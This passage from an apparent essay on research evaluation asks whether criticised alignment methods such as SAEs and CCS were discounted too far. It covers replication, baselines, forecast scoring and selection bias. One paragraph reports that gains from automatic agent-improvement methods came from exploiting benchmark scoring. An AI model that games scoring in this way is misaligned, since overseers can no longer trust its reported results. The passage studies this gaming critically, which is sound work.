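Citation counts also don't fall much when a finding fails to replicate. *Failing to replicate predicts citation declines in psychology* (Clark, Connor and Isch, 2023) followed 228 psychology papers whose findings failed when other researchers repeated the studies. It estimated that the failures reduced citations by 14%, from about 24 a year to 21, and that the effect grew over time. In other studies it mentions, between 3% and 12% of later citations were critical, so approving citations probably fell somewhat further. *Self-correction in science* found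 that retraction cuts citations by more than half, but that retracted papers still get about two a year.

Steady citations are poor evidence that a criticised result was sound. Someone has to read the later papers to measure how many of them depend on the result, and even then the dependence can be unclear. For example, it is unclear whether internal coherence maximization depends on the idea behind contrast-consistent search (CCS).

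### Baselines that move

The most direct measure is how much a method improves on a baseline, but this depends as much on the baseline as on the method. McGreivy and Hakim (2024), in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, reviewed papers that used machine learning to solve the equations of fluid flow and similar problems. They found weak baselines in 60 of the 76 papers that claimed to beat standard numerical methods.

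One common mistake was to compare a fast, rough neural network with a slow, very accurate solver. The solver also runs faster at lower accuracy, so the network's apparent speed advantage may come from its lower accuracy. McGreivy and Hakim therefore require a comparison with an efficient solver at equal accuracy or equal running time. They repeated ten of the comparisons with stronger baselines, and the standard method won seven.

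A weak baseline can make an improvement look much larger. *AutoTuneBench* (2026) reports graphics-processor code that ran 10.6 times as fast as a naive version but only 2.03 times as fast as the version the search started from. *A Living Leaderboard for Graph Machine Learning* (2026) found that 67.1% of the papers it analysed gave at least one baseline a significantly worse score than another paper had already reported for the same method.

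Baselines also improve after a result comes out. Ellington, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Construction of Strong Simple Baselines*, took 36 prediction tasks from papers in leading science journals, each of which had introduced a deep learning method. They gave Claude Opus 5 the data and let it write a program that could run for 30 minutes without a graphics processor. They scored each attempt by

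strength = (baseline − trivial) / (published − trivial),

where "trivial" is the score of a rule such as always guessing the most common answer. If guessing gets 50%, the published method 90% and the new baseline 86%, the strength is 36/40, or 0.9. The median over the 36 tasks was 0.955, and on 12 tasks the baseline equalled or beat the published method.

The comparison somewhat favored the baselines. The task description usually included the published score, and some of the programs weren't simple: 47 of the 157 that produced a score used a neural network library. More than half, though, used boosted decision trees, a well-established technique. Experts could have built many of these baselines when the original papers came out, but it would have taken them much longer.

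A method can add value when it appears and none three years later. Natural language autoencoders did better than SAEs in the replayed auditing game, which made SAEs less useful to an auditor choosing a tool in 2026. That doesn't show that anyone overrated SAEs in 2024, when the newer method didn't exist. Today's methods are the right baseline for choosing a tool now, but judging whether a result was discounted too far in the past requires comparing it with the methods available at the time.

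### Forecasts that someone can score

A dated forecast avoids some of these problems because it commits the forecaster before the outcome is known. A standard way to score one is

(p − x)²,

where p is the stated probability and x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Someone who gives 95% to an event that happens scores 0.0025, and someone who gives 70% scores 0.09. If the event doesn't happen, the scores are about 0.90 and 0.49. Always saying 50% scores 0.25, so a confident critic gains a little by being right and loses a lot by being wrong.

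People can predict fairly well how research will turn out when the question is clear. The SCORE programme, a large study of the social and behavioural sciences, asked people to predict whether published findings would hold up in new data. The Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026) reports that forecasts collected by two methods were right 76% and 78% of the time, much better than guessing, since about half of the findings held up. None of three automated methods predicted the outcomes consistently.

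Those forecasters knew which test of success would be used, and the choice of test makes a large difference. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (Tyner et al., 2026) applied 13 definitions of success to the same replications and got success rates from 28.6% to 74.8%. *Evaluation of replication success* (López-Nicolás, 2026) found that one original study and one replication often don't contain enough information for a firm conclusion under any of the 13. A forecast that a discounted method "won't be useful" is much vaguer than any of these definitions.

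The main difficulty in alignment research is that few critics make forecasts. The critics of CCS were unusual in publishing probabilities. Google DeepMind's researchers wrote only that SAE techniques were unlikely to be a gamechanger any time soon, and no later result could show exactly how right or wrong they were.

### Three revivals out of twenty

Even perfect measures would mislead if researchers applied them only to results that recovered. Suppose critics discount 20 results, and a few years later three of them are back in use. A historian studies those three and finds that the critics went too far each time. Excessive discounting now looks almost universal, but the historian would find the same thing whether the critics had gone too far on all 20 results or only on those three.

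| | Overshoot is rare | Overshoot is common |
|---|---|---|
| Discounted too far, later revived | 3 | 3 |
| Discounted too far, never revived | 1 | 9 |
| Discounted fairly, never revived | 16 | 8 |
| Overshoot among the 3 revived results | 100% | 100% |
| Overshoot among the other 17 | 6% | 53% |
| Overshoot among all 20 | 20% | 60% |

The historian can tell these histories apart only by examining the 17 results that nobody has retested, and the lack of retesting makes them the hardest to judge. Choosing three of the 20 at random would remove the bias but provide very little information. If overshoot is rare, about half of such samples would contain no example of it.

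If critics gave each of 20 discounted results a 15% chance of recovering, they should expect three to recover, so three revivals would be consistent with good judgement. A revival is therefore a reason to reread the criticism, but it doesn't prove that the critics were unfair.

SAEs, utility indifference and CCS are a biased sample because people still write papers about all three years after the main criticism, which is why there is enough evidence to discuss them. An alignment idea that people abandoned in 2019 and never mentioned again might have been a worse case of excessive discounting, or people might have been right to abandon it. We can therefore use these three cases to study how excessive discounting happens, but not to estimate how often it does.

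### Why some decline is correct

A result's standing should usually fall somewhat after its first success, even if nobody made a mistake, because of what economists call the winner's curse. *Why Current Publication Practices May Distort Science* gives the example of oil companies bidding for drilling rights. Their estimates of the reserves may be right on average, but the company with the highest estimate bids the most, so the winner has usually overestimated. Research has the same problem because the most striking results get the most attention.

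Suppose many teams test methods that all improve accuracy by 2 points, and chance shifts each measurement by up to 3 points either way, with every size of error equally likely. The measured gains then range from −1 to 5. If only gains of 4 or more attract attention, the celebrated methods will have an average measured gain of 4.5. New tests of those methods will show an average gain of about 2. Researchers who then lower their estimate from 4.5 to zero discount the methods too far, because the methods still improve accuracy by 2 points.

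Even findings that turn out to be real are often exaggerated. *Replication Validity of Initial Association Studies* compared first reports in medicine with later analyses that pooled many studies. In 256 cases both found a significant effect in the same direction, but 150 of the first reports had overstated it by more than half, and 97 of those had more than doubled it. In the SCORE replications, the median correlation fell from 0.25 to 0.10. Tyner and colleagues note that part of that drop was to be expected because they had chosen only positive results to repeat.

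Weak tests can also inflate results, so a spectacular first result is a reason for some caution. *The Resolution Hypothesis* (2026) examined the largest reported gains from methods that automatically improve AI agents, some of them between 10 and 40 percentage points. Adding one sentence reproduced the gains, because a single behaviour earned marks across most of a benchmark. The gains vanished once the researchers fixed the scoring. In fluid dynamics, McGreivy and Hakim similarly found that papers with fair baselines tended to report smaller improvements.

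Readers are more likely to repeat a striking failure than a mixed result, so the best-known negative finding will often be one of the more extreme. For instance, people who quote only the worst scores from the test of SAEs on artificial data leave out a design that did much better. Anyone who corrects for exaggeration in the original papers should also correct for it in the criticism.

### Perceptrons and the proof that people stretched

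The most famous supposed case of overshoot in AI concerns the perceptron, a simple neural network that Frank Rosenblatt developed in the late 1950s. In its most basic form, it multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and answers yes if the total is above a threshold t. Suppose it has two inputs, each 0 or 1, and should answer yes only if exactly one of them is 1. The weights must then satisfy

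w₁ > t, w₂ > t, w₁ + w₂ ≤ t and 0 ≤ t.

The first two conditions give w₁ + w₂ > 2t, and 2t is at least t because t isn't negative. That contradicts the third condition, so no such weights exist. An intermediate layer of two units solves the problem. One unit detects whether at least one input is 1, the other detects whether both are, and the output unit subtracts the second from the first.

In their 1969 book *Perceptrons*, Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved deeper results about networks that do have an intermediate layer. For example, such a network can decide whether the number of lit points in an image is odd or even only if at least one intermediate unit connects to every point. This was discouraging for researchers who had hoped to build machines from units that each took input from a small part of the image. But it didn't show that larger networks with more connections would fail.

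Minsky and Papert went further in a 1971 report aimed at funding agencies. They wrote that almost nothing was known about networks with more layers, but that they believed such networks could do little more than simple perceptrons. This conjecture turned out to be wrong. In 1986 David Rumelhart and his colleagues reported that they had overcome the problems in Minsky and Papert's book, and called the pair's pessimism about learning in multilayer machines misplaced.

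It is harder to say whether the book wrongly halted neural network research. Funding and interest did decline in the 1970s, and many people blame the book. Minsky and Papert replied in 1988 that the field had stalled because nobody had found a better learning rule than Rosenblatt's. Some researchers kept working on neural networks throughout the period. A commenter on *The Perceptron Controversy*, an essay on LessWrong, argued that the necessary hardware would have been unaffordable anyway. That is only one person's opinion, but anyone who claims the book set AI back twenty years has to address it.

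The sociologist Mikel Olazaran argued that the book's arguments didn't settle the matter by themselves. In his account, the view that researchers had to abandon neural networks became official as symbolic AI, which uses explicit rules and symbols, gained funding and authority. When neural networks revived in the late 1980s, people rewrote the history of the dispute, and each version suited the side that was ahead at the time.

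The dispute over *Perceptrons* supports the narrow lesson that a correct proof about one class of systems can make an unproved belief about a larger class seem more credible. People make the same kind of mistake when they treat the 2015 theorems on utility indifference as if they applied to every compensation scheme. But the dispute can't show that such mistakes are common, since people remember it largely because neural networks later made a spectacular comeback.

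### Papers that lay uncited for decades

Studies of delayed recognition avoid that bias by starting from every paper in a large database. Ke, Ferrara and colleagues (2015), in *Defining and Identifying Sleeping Beauties in Science*, analysed 22 million papers. They drew a straight line from each paper's citations in its first year to its citations in its best year, and measured how far the real history fell below that line:

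B = Σ (ℓₜ − cₜ) / max(1, cₜ),

where cₜ is the number of citations in year t, ℓₜ is the height of the line, and the sum runs up to the best year. A paper with no citations for ten years and then 20 in year ten has a line that rises by 2 a year, so B = 0 + 2 + 4 + … + 18 = 90. A paper whose citations rise steadily has a B of zero.

The vast majority of papers had low values, but there was no clear gap between ordinary papers and extreme cases. Many of the most extreme became important in a different field. One was Karl Pearson's 1901 paper on what became principal component analysis, which later rivalled CCS on contrast pairs. Statisticians had used the technique for decades before citations to the paper rose sharply, so late citation doesn't always mean that a result went unused until then.

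The Scientist's *The Myth of Delayed Recognition* counted only papers that were rarely cited for five years and highly cited over the next 15, and concluded from 450,000 papers published in 1980 that such cases are rare. The two studies disagree less than their summaries suggest, since this one set a high threshold and the other measured a continuous range. *On the citation lifecycle of papers with delayed recognition* looked at papers that went uncited for ten years. Most declined right after their first citation, which was often their only one.

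These studies give good reason not to expect neglected work to become famous. They provide little evidence about overshoot, because they cover neglected work rather than criticized work. A paper that people praise at once and reject a year later gets many early citations, so its B score is low even if the idea recovers. Estimating how often discounted results deserve a revival would require starting with a list of results that critics had attacked, and nobody seems to have made one for AI alignment.

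### The costs of the two errors

How much overshoot matters depends on what it costs to drop a useful idea and what it costs to keep funding a dead one. If an idea has a probability p of proving useful, would then be worth V, and costs C to pursue, it deserves funding when

p × V > C.

Suppose V, the value of success, is 100, a two-person project costs 3, a full team costs 20, and for simplicity either would succeed if the idea is sound. The small project is worth funding if p, the probability that the idea is sound, is above 3%, and the full team if p is above 20%. A critic who puts p at 5% and a defender who puts it at 15% should therefore agree to disband the team and keep the small project. Much of the argument over whether a method is dead may not affect what anyone should do next.

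The harm from abandoning an idea also depends on who else is working on it. If one laboratory stops and others continue, little is lost. But if everyone stops because they have all heard the same verdict, a mistake may last for years. Publishing the code, the trained models and the reasons for stopping makes it easier for someone to pick up the work later.

Funding a dead idea wastes time that researchers could have spent on something better. *Effect Declines Are Systematic, Strong, and Ubiquitous*, a study of intelligence research, warns that an exaggerated first result can influence a field for years and often gets more citations than the studies that correct it. In AI safety, a developer could also trust a method that doesn't work, which is worse. A truth detector that fails in a research project costs some salaries, but if it is used to monitor a deployed model, it could hide a dangerous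 fault. A low estimate of a method's reliability can therefore justify keeping it out of safety decisions without justifying an end to research on it.

Researchers can't retest every finding. *Low replicability can support robust and efficient science* uses a simulation in which researchers mainly repeat findings that attract unusual interest, typically those above the 90th percentile for citations. Most papers attract little, and almost 40% of the psychology articles used for the model had five citations or fewer after three years. Concentrating on popular findings saves effort, but a discounted result has by definition lost interest, so this rule would seldom select it, and someone has to schedule its retest separately.

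### What to record and what to check

The best time to prepare for that second hearing is during the backlash, before anyone knows how the story ends. Someone judging a result should record:

1. The headline claim in its authors' words, along with separate descriptions of the tool, the idea behind it and the problem it was meant to solve.
2. What the critics tested, including the models, tasks and data, and which of those four parts their evidence affects.
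3. The best baseline available on that date, how much effort went into tuning it, and the size and uncertainty of the difference.
4. What people concluded, with dated quotations from researchers who didn't write the criticism, and any decisions to stop work.
5. Forecasts from critics and defenders, with a probability, a deadline and a test that would settle each one.
6. Every other result in the field that met serious criticism in the same year.

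The fourth item is most often missing. Nobody can measure overshoot later without a record of what people believed, and a short survey would be a much better record than recollections of conversations. The last item addresses the selection problem by fixing the list of results before anyone can tell which will recover.

Two years later, the judge should return to the whole list, including results that have produced no new papers. Rerunning each result's main comparison against both the old baseline and the best current one is the most informative step. *Big Claims, Small Margins* (2026) recommends tuning baselines with the same budget as the new method, and warns that a non-significant difference doesn't prove that two methods are equal. AI models can now build many such baselines in half an hour, so this takes less work than it used to. If the method beats the old baseline but not the new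 one, it was useful but later work has surpassed it. If it beats neither on the tasks in its headline claim, the critics were right about those tasks.

The judge should then take a random sample of later papers that cite the result and sort them by whether they cite it as a warning, cite it as a courtesy or depend on it. For a few of the papers that appear to depend on it, the judge should test this by removing the borrowed part. The judge should also check whether the criticism held up, because benchmarks can be noisy and a critic's baseline can have had an unfair advantage. After scoring the forecasts, the judge can compare the beliefs recorded during the backlash with the evidence available then. If people wrote off the whole idea when the critics had tested only one tool, they discounted it too far, even if the idea never recovers.

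Two years suits experimental methods, because new models and tests arrive quickly, but it is too short for theory. Holtman's detailed proofs came five years after the 2015 paper on corrigibility, and Hudson's reward rule came ten years after it, so a judge checking in 2017 would have found little reason to change the verdict on utility indifference. For a theoretical result, the judge should check again whenever someone relaxes one of the original assumptions.
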